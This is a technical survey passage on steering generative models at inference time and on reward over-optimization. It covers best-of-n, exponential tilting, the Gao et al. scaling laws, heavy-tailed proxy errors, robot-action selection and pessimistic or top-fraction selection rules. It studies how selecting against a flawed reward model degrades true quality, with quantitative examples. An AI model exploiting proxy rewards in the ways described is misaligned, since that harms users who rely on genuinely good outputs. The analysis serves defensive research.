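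Linear rewards have a convenient property. Write the noisy embedding as z̃ = τz + √τ·ε, where ε is standard normal noise and τ increases as the noise is removed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean embedding z given z̃ is proportional to

P(z)·exp( z̃·z − τ‖z‖²/2 ).

Tilting by exp(βa·z), where the vector a defines the reward, only replaces the original network's input z̃ with z̃ + βa, so generating an image takes no more computation than usual. The researchers also shift τ slightly to keep the network's inputs close to those used in training. Few rewards can be handled this easily, and Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards.

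The team tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and estimated the exact tilt by reweighting ordinary samples. They compared the method with this estimate on aesthetic score and precision, the share of generated images that resemble a real image of the same class. Both measures stayed close to the estimate up to β = 3.5 per standard deviation of the score. At that strength, the method matched best-of-16 on both measures with a sixteenth of the GPU time. Agreement on two averages is stronger evidence that the distributions match than a high reward alone, but it does not prove it.

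Beyond β = 3.5, no estimate of the exact tilt was available for comparison. The aesthetic score kept rising, but fewer images looked realistic. Images from Feynman–Kac steering remained more realistic at these strengths, but took 15 to 17 times as much compute.

### Remedies for degenerate weights

In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) try to prevent degeneracy by starting with better particles. They point out that the gradient's push is proportional to the noise added in a step, so it fades towards the end of sampling, when a particle in a poor region most needs correcting. Their method scores starting noises by the reward of the predicted image and runs a Markov chain that favours high scores. For FLUX, the starting noise has 65,536 dimensions, so they use a proposal rule that still works in very high dimensions.

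Ψ-Sampler reached the highest optimized reward on all three tasks tested: placing objects in given boxes, drawing a given number of objects, and raising aesthetic quality. It at least matched the other methods on held-out rewards.

Oh and colleagues found that such a chain can get stuck, for example with only two of four objects in the right boxes. Their method, PATHS, runs several chains in parallel, each with a different tilt strength. In one run the strengths were β, β/2, β/4 and β/8, and PATHS proposed swapping states between neighbouring chains every five steps. The weakly tilted chains move freely, and a swap always succeeds if the more weakly tilted chain has the state with the higher reward. PATHS did better than TDS, DAS and Ψ-Sampler on placement and counting, most clearly for complex prompts.

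Whether the starting noise should be tilted depends on the sampler. If the steps add enough randomness to make the finished image independent of the starting noise, every start has the same ideal score, and ordinary noise is already correct. Choosing starts by predicted reward then adds computation without bringing the images closer to T. The choice matters when the steps add little randomness, and in models trained to generate images in a few nearly direct steps. Early predictions are also more accurate in these models, which is one reason Yoon and colleagues give for their approach.

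Wang and colleagues instead learn a twisting function, an intermediate score that also changes how particles move. They generate images, weight the path that produced each one, and train the function to make heavily weighted paths more likely. A few paths could dominate this training, so they first raise all the weights to a power between 0 and 1. If four paths have weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1, a power of 1/2 reduces the largest share from 97% to 77%. They choose the power so that the new distribution stays in a trust region, meaning within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. They prove that the variance of the remaining weights falls steadily as the distribution moves towards the target in this way.

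*VGAS* (Kim, 2026) addresses a mismatch that arises when the resampling temperature stays fixed while the step-by-step changes in predicted reward become more similar across particles. In diffusion models of DNA, proteins and small molecules, Kim found that the spread of these changes fell by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 during generation. Suppose a particle one standard deviation above the average initially gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one. With a fixed temperature, such a particle would get only 1.31 times the weight at the end after a 3.7-fold fall in spread, and 1.04 times after a 27.7-fold fall.

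VGAS divides each change by the current spread, so selection stays equally strong throughout. On the DNA task, replacing the fixed temperature with this rule raised the median predicted activity from 6.84 to 7.33, and on the protein task it raised predicted stability from 0.85 to 1.29.

But weak selection at the end is not necessarily an error. When the temperature differs at each step, the weights no longer telescope, and Kim proves that they depend on the whole path. VGAS also omits the correction for its modified steps, so its higher rewards are not evidence that it matches T more closely. It may still do so when there are few particles and the predictions are poor. On a small grid with a known target, Kim found that each component of VGAS reduced the distance to that target.

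### Scores that the sampler did not optimize

A sampler that is better at raising the reward it targets does not necessarily produce better images. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-8 with eight-particle Feynman–Kac steering on FLUX. It also measured GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains what the prompt asks for.

SMC needs random steps because copies of an image would otherwise stay identical. But at the usual number of steps, random sampling gives blurrier images than deterministic sampling, so it changes the base distribution before any selection begins. GLASS Flows run a short deterministic process from fresh noise within each step, which keeps the randomness without losing quality. The table shows results when the sampler optimized CLIP (agreement between image and text) or ImageReward (a model of human preferences).

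| Method | Steps | CLIP | GenEval | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | deterministic | 34.9 | 63.2 | 0.88 | 63.2 |
| Best-of-8 | deterministic | 38.5 | 70.6 | 1.31 | 71.8 |
| Best-of-8 | random | 36.9 | 60.8 | 1.16 | 65.3 |
| Feynman–Kac | random | 39.0 | 64.1 | 1.19 | 63.8 |
| Best-of-8 | GLASS | 38.8 | 71.8 | 1.32 | 71.9 |
| Feynman–Kac | GLASS | 39.8 | 72.6 | 1.40 | 74.3 |

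Feynman–Kac steering with random steps scores higher than deterministic best-of-8 on CLIP but 6.5 points lower on GenEval. With GLASS steps, resampling improves both the optimized reward and GenEval, though best-of-8 already gives most of the GenEval gain over a single image.

Wang and colleagues found a similar difference on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older text-to-image model. With eight images per prompt in total, their learned twisting reached an ImageReward of 0.979, against 0.945 for best-of-8 and 0.930 for Feynman–Kac steering. On GenEval it scored 0.601, below best-of-8 at 0.670 and Feynman–Kac steering at 0.630. It also scored slightly lower than best-of-8 on another preference model, 0.270 against 0.276.

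The semantic method of Karczewski and colleagues did better on this kind of test. At equal LAION scores, its images scored higher than those of every competing method on MUSIQ and NIMA, two aesthetic predictors that do not use CLIP. By contrast, when Jain and colleagues used Feynman–Kac steering to raise the LAION score of animal pictures, it achieved the highest scores of the methods they compared, but the images were visibly over-optimized for every prompt.

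Diversity is harder to interpret, because the exact tilted distribution is usually also less diverse than the base model. In a text experiment by Wang and colleagues, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.94 for the base model to 0.90 with best-of-48, 0.89 with Feynman–Kac steering and 0.83 with learned twisting. We can't tell which method lost too much diversity without knowing the target's value.

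The choice of measure also matters. Kim found that the average distance between pairs of sequences did not reveal a collapse that was obvious from the nearest-neighbour distance and the share of unique sequences. For example, a set with ten copies each of two very different sequences has a large average distance, even though 18 of the 20 are redundant.

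## When does more selection lower true quality?

More selection lowers true quality when the outputs at the very top of the proxy ranking are worse, on average, than those a little further down. A larger n or β then moves probability from better outputs to worse ones. Matching the target exactly does not prevent this, because the target is built from the proxy and also favours the top-ranked outputs.

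### The rise and fall of true reward

Researchers had often noticed this effect, called over-optimization or reward hacking, but collecting enough human judgments to measure it precisely was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. They also used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. As n increased, the proxy reward of the selected answers kept rising, while their true reward rose and then fell.

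For best-of-n, the gain in true reward closely followed the formula

d·( a − b·d ), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with up to 60,000 candidates. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence. If the true reward peaks at 100 candidates, or 3.6 nats, the formula puts it back at the base model's level at 14.5 nats, or about five million candidates. So the fall can be slow. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

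Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data size, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Their experiments used a judge with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward grew roughly like √(log M). In their theory, the useful KL budget grows like log M, so ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats.

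The theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside the pair. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, so the experimental fit is better evidence than the theory. The fit clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990).

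Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-n with the exponential tilt, computed exactly on each pool of 8,192 answers. The peak reward depended on M in the same way. The limit therefore comes from the proxy, and a more accurate sampler would not remove it.

### Only the top of the ranking counts

For best-of-n, we can write the expected true reward exactly. The proxy quantile u of the winning candidate has density n·u^(n−1), as derived earlier. Among the outputs at a given quantile, the winner is an ordinary draw from the base model. Let Q(u) be the mean true reward of those outputs. (This Q is a curve, always written with its argument u, and not the induced distribution.) Averaging over the winner's quantile gives the expected true reward of best-of-n:

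V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of over-optimization on this identity. As n grows, nearly all the weight moves to the top of the ranking, so best-of-n depends roughly on the top 1/n. With 100 candidates, the winner has a 63% chance of coming from the top 1% and about a 95% chance of coming from the top 3%.

A reward model can therefore score very well on ordinary measures and still fail. Suppose Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile, but the top 1% of outputs have a true reward of 0. If the true reward depends only on the quantile, this proxy ranks 98% of random pairs correctly. V(n) is n/(n+1)·0.99^(n+1), which rises from 0.49 for a single draw to 0.81 at n = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.36 at n = 100 and almost to zero at n = 1,000.

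Experiments with small n can miss a proxy's defects among its highest-scoring outputs. If two proxies have the same curve except in the top fraction δ, their values of V(n) differ by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. A defect in the top 1 in 100,000 outputs therefore changes V(100) by at most 0.1% of that range, but it can largely determine V(1,000,000). An experiment with K candidates can't rule out a fall in V(n) when n is larger than K.

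### How often can the curve turn?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a theorem about the possible shapes of V(n). It applies to families of distributions over proxy quantiles with a strength parameter θ, such as n, under two conditions:

- When θ increases, the density grows by a larger factor at higher quantiles.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to θ increases with the quantile.

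Best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and the exponential tilt of quantiles all meet both conditions. By the theorem, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as θ grows or has exactly one turning point. The slopes of Q(u) at the two ends of the ranking determine which of four cases applies.

| Case | Slope of Q(u) at the bottom | Slope of Q(u) at the top | Effect of more selection |
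|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | up | up | helps |
| Reward hacking | up | down | helps, then hurts |
| Reward grokking | down | up | hurts, then helps |
| Immediate decline | down | down | hurts |

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. V(n) then has two turning points, rising from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falling to 0.05 near n = 45, and rising again towards 1. Adding a tiny upward slope to the true reward would even put this example in the row for monotonic improvement.

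Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold. V(n) has no more turning points than Q(u), so the four cases are correct if Q(u) itself turns at most once. The proof uses a formula for the value of one more candidate:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ·(1−u) dQ(u).

A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the best of the first n. The winner moves from below quantile u to above it with probability uⁿ·(1−u), since the first n candidates must all lie below u and the new one above it. This probability is largest at u = n/(n+1), so whether the new candidate helps depends mainly on whether Q(u) is rising or falling near that point. If Q(u) rises and then falls, a larger n shifts weight from the rising part to the falling part, so once an extra candidate fails to help, no later one will. Tuning methods such as HedgeTune look for the n at which expected true quality peaks. If Q(u) turns down early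 enough, this peak is at n = 1, and any selection lowers expected true quality.

For the target T, raising β increases the expected true reward as long as true and proxy reward are positively correlated among T's outputs. A strong correlation among the base model's outputs doesn't guarantee this, because T may concentrate on outputs where the relationship is different.

### Good answers and lucky errors

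Gui and colleagues explain why Q(u) might start to fall by writing the proxy score as the true reward plus an error. A very high score can come from a good answer or from a large error in the answer's favour. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half the answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. A good answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and a bad one when its error is s. If errors are independent of quality and have density p, the odds that an answer scoring s is good are p(s−1)/p(s). The table gives these odds for three such distributions of scale 1. In the last column, errors are normally distributed but twice as large on bad answers as on good ones.

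| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) | Normal, larger on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 33 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 | about 10⁻¹² |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of a good answer. V(n) never falls and slowly approaches the highest possible true reward.

The density of Laplace errors falls off exponentially on both sides, so the odds that an answer is good stop changing once its score is above 1. V(n) therefore levels off at 73% good answers, the same success rate as the target built from the true reward at β = 1. In general, if the Laplace errors have scale b, best-of-n with unlimited candidates has the same expected true reward as that target at β = 1/b.

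Student-t errors have heavy tails, so an enormous error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one. Extreme scores therefore carry almost no information about quality, and V(n) falls back to the base model's average as n grows. V(n) peaks at about 5, 11 and 23 candidates for 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, respectively, and the peak is in nearly the same place for error scales of 1 and 3. V(n) eventually returns to the base model's average even if only a small share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normal, but a smaller share means this takes more candidates.

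Independent errors like these can undo the benefit of selection, but they cannot make unlimited selection worse than no selection. For unlimited selection to be worse, the errors must depend on quality, as in the last column. Bad answers there have the largest errors, so almost all extreme scores come from them, and V(n) tends to zero.

If errors are independent of true rewards and the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, more candidates never hurt, whatever the distribution of true rewards. If the logarithm is not concave, Q(u) falls somewhere for some true reward that takes only two values. Gao and colleagues had already shown that independent normal errors could not explain their results if true rewards were also normal. They suspected that the proxies fail on outputs unlike their training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer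 answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### A grid of simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of true reward, six correlations between true and proxy reward, and nine kinds of error, with up to 512 candidates. Of the 54 settings with uniformly distributed true rewards, which match the theory's assumptions, 24 showed a clear fall in true reward. These were exactly the settings with Student-t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. Normal and Laplace errors never caused a fall. With Student-t errors of 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward kept rising up to 512 candidates, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls back.

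A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline in true reward but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 to 32 candidates and shrank the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward.

Another 12 settings had normal errors whose size depended on quality. When errors were larger on good answers, true reward was highest at n = 512 in all six settings. True reward fell clearly in four of the six settings where errors were larger on bad answers, and in the worst it dropped 1.94 standard deviations, ending below the base average. One proxy in this group ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet true reward still fell by 0.60 after peaking at 32 candidates. The simulations show how early the predicted failures can occur, but their errors were chosen to match the theory, so the results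 are not evidence about the errors of real reward models.

### When the KL penalty fails too

Independent errors do less harm to the target T than to best-of-n. If the proxy reward is the true reward R plus an independent error ε, the weight factorizes:

exp( β(R+ε) ) = exp(βR)·exp(βε).

Tilting by the proxy therefore gives the true reward the same distribution as the correct target would at the same β, and the error only increases the divergence from the base model. If R and ε are both standard normal and β = 2, the mean true reward is 2 under both targets, but the KL divergence from the base model is 4 nats for the proxy target and 2 nats for the correct one.

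This argument holds only if the average of exp(βε) is finite. With unbounded heavy-tailed errors, this average is infinite for every positive β, so Z is infinite and the target does not exist. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how badly KL regularization can fail in this case.

A distribution can raise the expected proxy reward while staying close to the base model by giving extreme scores slightly more probability. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model. Raising the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 increases the expected proxy reward by about 15. The KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.0003 nats, because the output almost never changes. With a high enough threshold and a suitably small probability of exceeding it, the expected proxy reward can be made arbitrarily large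 while the divergence stays arbitrarily small. If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, the expected true reward hardly changes.

Best-of-n raises an output's probability by at most a factor of n, so it would need at least 10¹³ samples to match the increase above. A closer model of best-of-n in the same paper keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of these outputs returns to the base average if the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails. This agrees with the result for Student-t errors.

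Even light-tailed errors can keep selection from raising the true reward indefinitely if they depend on the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come mostly from these middling answers. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a given score. In either case the limit is finite, whereas with independent normal errors the true reward would grow without limit.

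### Are real reward models like this?

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails. One of them, Starling-7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a language model. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. A policy that returned the best text from this search 1% of the time would raise the expected reward by 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the fall in true quality observed by Gao and colleagues probably comes from errors that depend on quality. The test cannot rule out heavy tails that are too rare to appear in 16,000 responses.

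Gui and colleagues tested directly for falls in true quality, using tasks with checkable answers. A seven-billion-parameter language model wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH500 and in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring condition showed a statistically clear fall.

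That case was the Tulu-3 reward model on MATH500. When it scored the question and answer together, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and then barely changed. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and then fell by 6 percentage points by 256. The top 1% of answers went from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate.

In the failing case, the question was missing and the answer had moved into the user's part of the conversation. This unfamiliar format may have caused much of the damage, since the missing question alone does not explain it. When the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, accuracy peaked at 96 candidates and did not clearly fall afterwards. When they paired the answers with the wrong questions, accuracy peaked at 16 candidates, again without a clear fall.

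A broader test used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models released in 2024. Thirteen reward models on five tasks gave 65 combinations. In 59 of them, the top four of each 32 responses were at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Loss in accuracy by n = 32 |
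|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise and fall in true quality. For four of the other models, it was best not to select at all. The six are also poor reward models for this task by ordinary standards, since four of them ranked pairs less accurately than a coin toss. They are therefore not examples of models that rank well overall but have an unnoticed flaw in how they rank the top candidates.

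The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse without errors and to document the required function. The failures also depended on which language model wrote the code. The responses Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did.

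So clear failures are uncommon in these pools and, with the usual input format, occur only in code. But with 32 candidates, we can only test roughly the top 3% of the ranking. A user who draws thousands selects from much nearer the top, which this data doesn't cover.

### Selecting robot actions

A poor choice can do physical harm when the candidates are robot movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into short sequences of robot actions. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 sequences, and a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each. The score gave equal weight to safety and task progress.

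They then introduced errors into the simulator that scored the candidates, but ran the robot in an accurate one. The errors were 10 centimetres of noise in predicted object positions, or a simulated arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. Across 60 tasks, raising n from 1 to 75 still helped on average. Safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and to 4.5% with the accurate one.

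Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving human safety fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. But the researchers picked out these groups after seeing the results. The mean predicted score in this group fell over the same range, so it is not a clean case of a proxy rising while quality drops. A frying-pan task fits that description better, because the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between n = 5 and n = 75, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

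Khattar and colleagues also counted how often the rule chose an unsafe action that the faulty simulator had predicted to be safe. As n grew, this count rose from 17 to 50 with an unresponsive arm and from 16 to 42 with an over-responsive arm. With position noise, it rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, even when the rule first discarded every action predicted to be unsafe. Part of that last increase may come from the counting method, which left out 268 decisions at n = 5 because no candidate appeared safe, but left out none at n = 75.

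Soft best-of-n should rely less than ordinary best-of-n on a single over-optimistic score. The table compares the two at 75 candidates, using the best of four β values for each error.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-n | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-n | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
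| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The improvements are modest. With 600 episodes per setting, a four-point difference in safe completion could be chance, and choosing the best β afterwards makes the gains look larger. The two best results are higher than the 49.8% for best-of-n with an accurate simulator. If that difference is real, softer selection helps with more than simulator errors. Even the accurate simulator's score is a proxy, since it covers only five control steps of a task that can take up to 200.

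## Is best-of-n still a good rule when the reward model is wrong?

Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible rule for winning comparisons against the base model, but another rule has a better worst-case guarantee for achieving a high expected true reward. These conclusions come from two theoretical papers, which also measure the reward model's error differently.

### What an imperfect reward model must cost

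*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures error by the squared difference between the proxy reward r and the true reward r*, averaged over the base model's outputs:

ε² = E_P[ (r − r*)² ].

A rule's regret is the expected true reward of a comparator S minus that of the rule. S can be any distribution we want to match.

The coverage coefficient describes how rare the comparator's outputs are under the base model:

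C = E_S[ S(x)/P(x) ].

This is 1 + χ², the same quantity that the number of candidates depended on earlier. A small C means good coverage. If S draws only from a set that has 1% probability under the base model, and keeps the base model's proportions within that set, then C = 100.

Coverage matters because ε measures the proxy's accuracy on ordinary outputs, but S may return unusual ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the comparator's outputs can be as large as √C·ε. The paper proves that some loss of this size is unavoidable. For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the method's regret is at least √C·ε/4, however many candidates it draws.

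For example, suppose the proxy gives every output the same score, but the true reward is 0.5 higher on a set of outputs that the base model produces 1% of the time. Then ε is only 0.05, but a comparator that draws only from this set beats the base model by almost 0.5. No rule that uses only the scores can find the set.

### Where best-of-n falls short

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper bounds the regret of best-of-n by

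C/n + √n·ε.

The first term is the loss from having too few candidates to do as well as S, and the second is the loss from relying on the proxy. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as the base model does, so the average error over its outputs is at most √n·ε. A larger n reduces the first term but increases the second.

The best compromise is n ≈ (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (C·ε²)^(1/3). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, that is 137 candidates and a regret of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for √C·ε. A matching lower bound shows that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n has a regret of at least order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms.

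The guarantee gets worse as n increases beyond its best value. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the proxy is otherwise exact. Then ε is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

Best-of-n matches the √C·ε rate, up to a logarithm, under a stricter coverage condition, which requires the largest value of S(x)/P(x) to be close to C. This condition holds when answers are either correct or incorrect and S is the base model restricted to correct answers, because the ratio is then the same for every output S can return. The condition fails for the bell-shaped rewards considered earlier. For example, when S is the exponential tilt with β = 2, C is 55 but the largest ratio is infinite.

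### A linear tilt

The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. It aims for the distribution that maximizes

E_Q(r) − χ²(Q‖P)/(2β),

which is

Q(x) = P(x)·max( 0, β·(r(x) − λ) ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output's weight therefore grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example, the best answer has a probability of 12% at β = 2 and 42% at β = 10. The exponential tilt gives it 20% and 99%.

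The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, β(r − λ)) over the candidates is 1.
3. Go through candidates in turn, accept each with probability max(0, r − λ)/(r_max − λ), and return the first one accepted.

If it accepts none, the theoretical version returns one more draw from the base model. In the experiments, the researchers used best-of-n instead.

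With rewards between 0 and 1, the linear tilt makes an output at most 1 + β times as likely as before, so rejection sampling needs about β candidates, times a logarithmic factor. The exponential tilt can multiply an output's probability by nearly exp(β). At β = 20, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

Once n is large enough for the chosen β, the regret is at most of order

√C·ε + C/β + β·ε²,

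which no longer depends on n. Setting β = √C/ε brings the bound down to the unavoidable √C·ε. For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this means β = 400 and at least several hundred candidates. Accuracy may still fall from an early peak as n grows, but the bound continues to hold.

The chi-squared penalty suits this problem because it limits the average squared density ratio, which multiplies the proxy's error in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. The paper notes that the KL-regularized target can therefore miss the √C·ε guarantee at every β, even with perfect sampling.

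### Four reward models on school mathematics

The researchers tested both rules on GSM8K, drawing from about 20,000 stored answers per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from the base model. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates, and InferenceTimePessimism used up to that many, with the best β for each pair of models.

| Base model | Rule | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
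|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Best-of-n | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| | Pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | Best-of-n | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| | Pessimism | +0.3 | +1.3 | +5.4 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Best-of-n | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| | Pessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | Best-of-n | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |
| | Pessimism | +5.2 | +14.4 | +27.5 | +29.7 |

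With the smallest reward model, best-of-n made all four base models less accurate, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the largest reward model, best-of-n was more accurate than pessimism for all four, by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B. Most of the other differences are small compared with the standard errors of one to two points.

The comparison gives pessimism an advantage because it tunes β but fixes n at a value where over-optimization is likely. The researchers found that best-of-n with a tuned n performed about as well as pessimism, which their theory predicts when answers are either correct or incorrect. They also tried open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, but the results from 128 questions with five repetitions were too noisy to show a difference between the rules.

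### Counting wins

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question both measures. People usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, and often evaluate the results that way too, so the numerical value of the true reward may mean little. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate, the probability that the returned answer is better under the true reward than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure error by ε_pw, the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two base outputs is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement.

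A short argument shows why best-of-n does well here. With continuous rewards, its win rate as judged by the proxy is n/(n+1). It makes no output more than n times as likely, so judging by the true reward instead changes the win rate by at most n·ε_pw. The true win rate is therefore at least

n/(n+1) − n·ε_pw.

A hundred candidates already give a proxy win rate of 99%, so there is little reason to sample more and expose the selection to more of the reward model's errors.

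Sriraman and Block prove a sharper bound for any comparator S. The regret in win rate is at most of order

n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/ε_pw),

where E_M is the part of S that lies above M times the base density. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below the order of M·ε_pw + E_M, even with the best M. So best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal up to a logarithm.

This result concerns worst cases, and the guarantee is weak for ordinary reward models. The simple bound above exceeds 50%, the win rate of a single base draw, only if the proxy misorders fewer than about 8% of pairs. When the opponent is another model, as in AlpacaEval, the error term is also multiplied by the largest density ratio between the opponent and the base model, and that ratio could be enormous for long answers.

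### Choosing at random from the top

Best-of-n can still over-optimize the win rate when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw n candidates and return a random one from the top n/M, rounded up. With many candidates, this approaches the base model restricted to the top 1/M of the proxy ranking. They show that this restricted distribution maximizes expected proxy reward minus a penalty on E_M. The regret is at most of order E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/n, so increasing n no longer weakens the guarantee.

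With the earlier proxy, which ranks the worst 1% of outputs highest, best-of-n peaked at a true reward of 0.81 with about ten candidates and fell to 0.36 with 100. Choosing at random from the top tenth of candidates also gives 0.81 with ten, but it reaches 0.85 with 100 and stays there as n grows, because the bad outputs never make up more than 10% of what it returns.

The paper states that the sampler's total variation distance from the exact top 1/M is at most 1/n, but the distance is of order √(M/n), or about 0.12 when M = 10 and n = 100. The guarantee still holds because the sampler's mistakes occur near the cut-off, where they lower the proxy win rate by at most 1/n.

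Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any factor c, there is a problem in this setting on which the chi-squared rule with the best β has at least c times the regret of the top-1/M rule with the best M. A variation on the last example shows how this can happen. Suppose the proxy gives the worst 1% of outputs a reward of 1, and ranks the others correctly but squeezes their rewards between 0 and 0.01. A β large enough to separate the other outputs gives most of the probability to the worst 1%, so no β raises the win rate above 50%. Choosing from the top tenth wins 86% of the time. The exponential tilt has the same weakness, because it too depends on the size of the reward gaps.

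### Why both results can be true

Win rate limits how much a rare, excellent output can matter. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a true reward of 1 and the rest have rewards between 0 and 0.01. With a perfect proxy, best-of-100 has a win rate of 99%, so further selection can add at most one percentage point. But best-of-100 returns the valuable output only 9.5% of the time, and its expected reward is about 0.1. Getting a high expected reward requires selecting much further into the tail, where a few errors in the proxy can do the most damage. The lower bound against best-of-n relies on such rare outputs.

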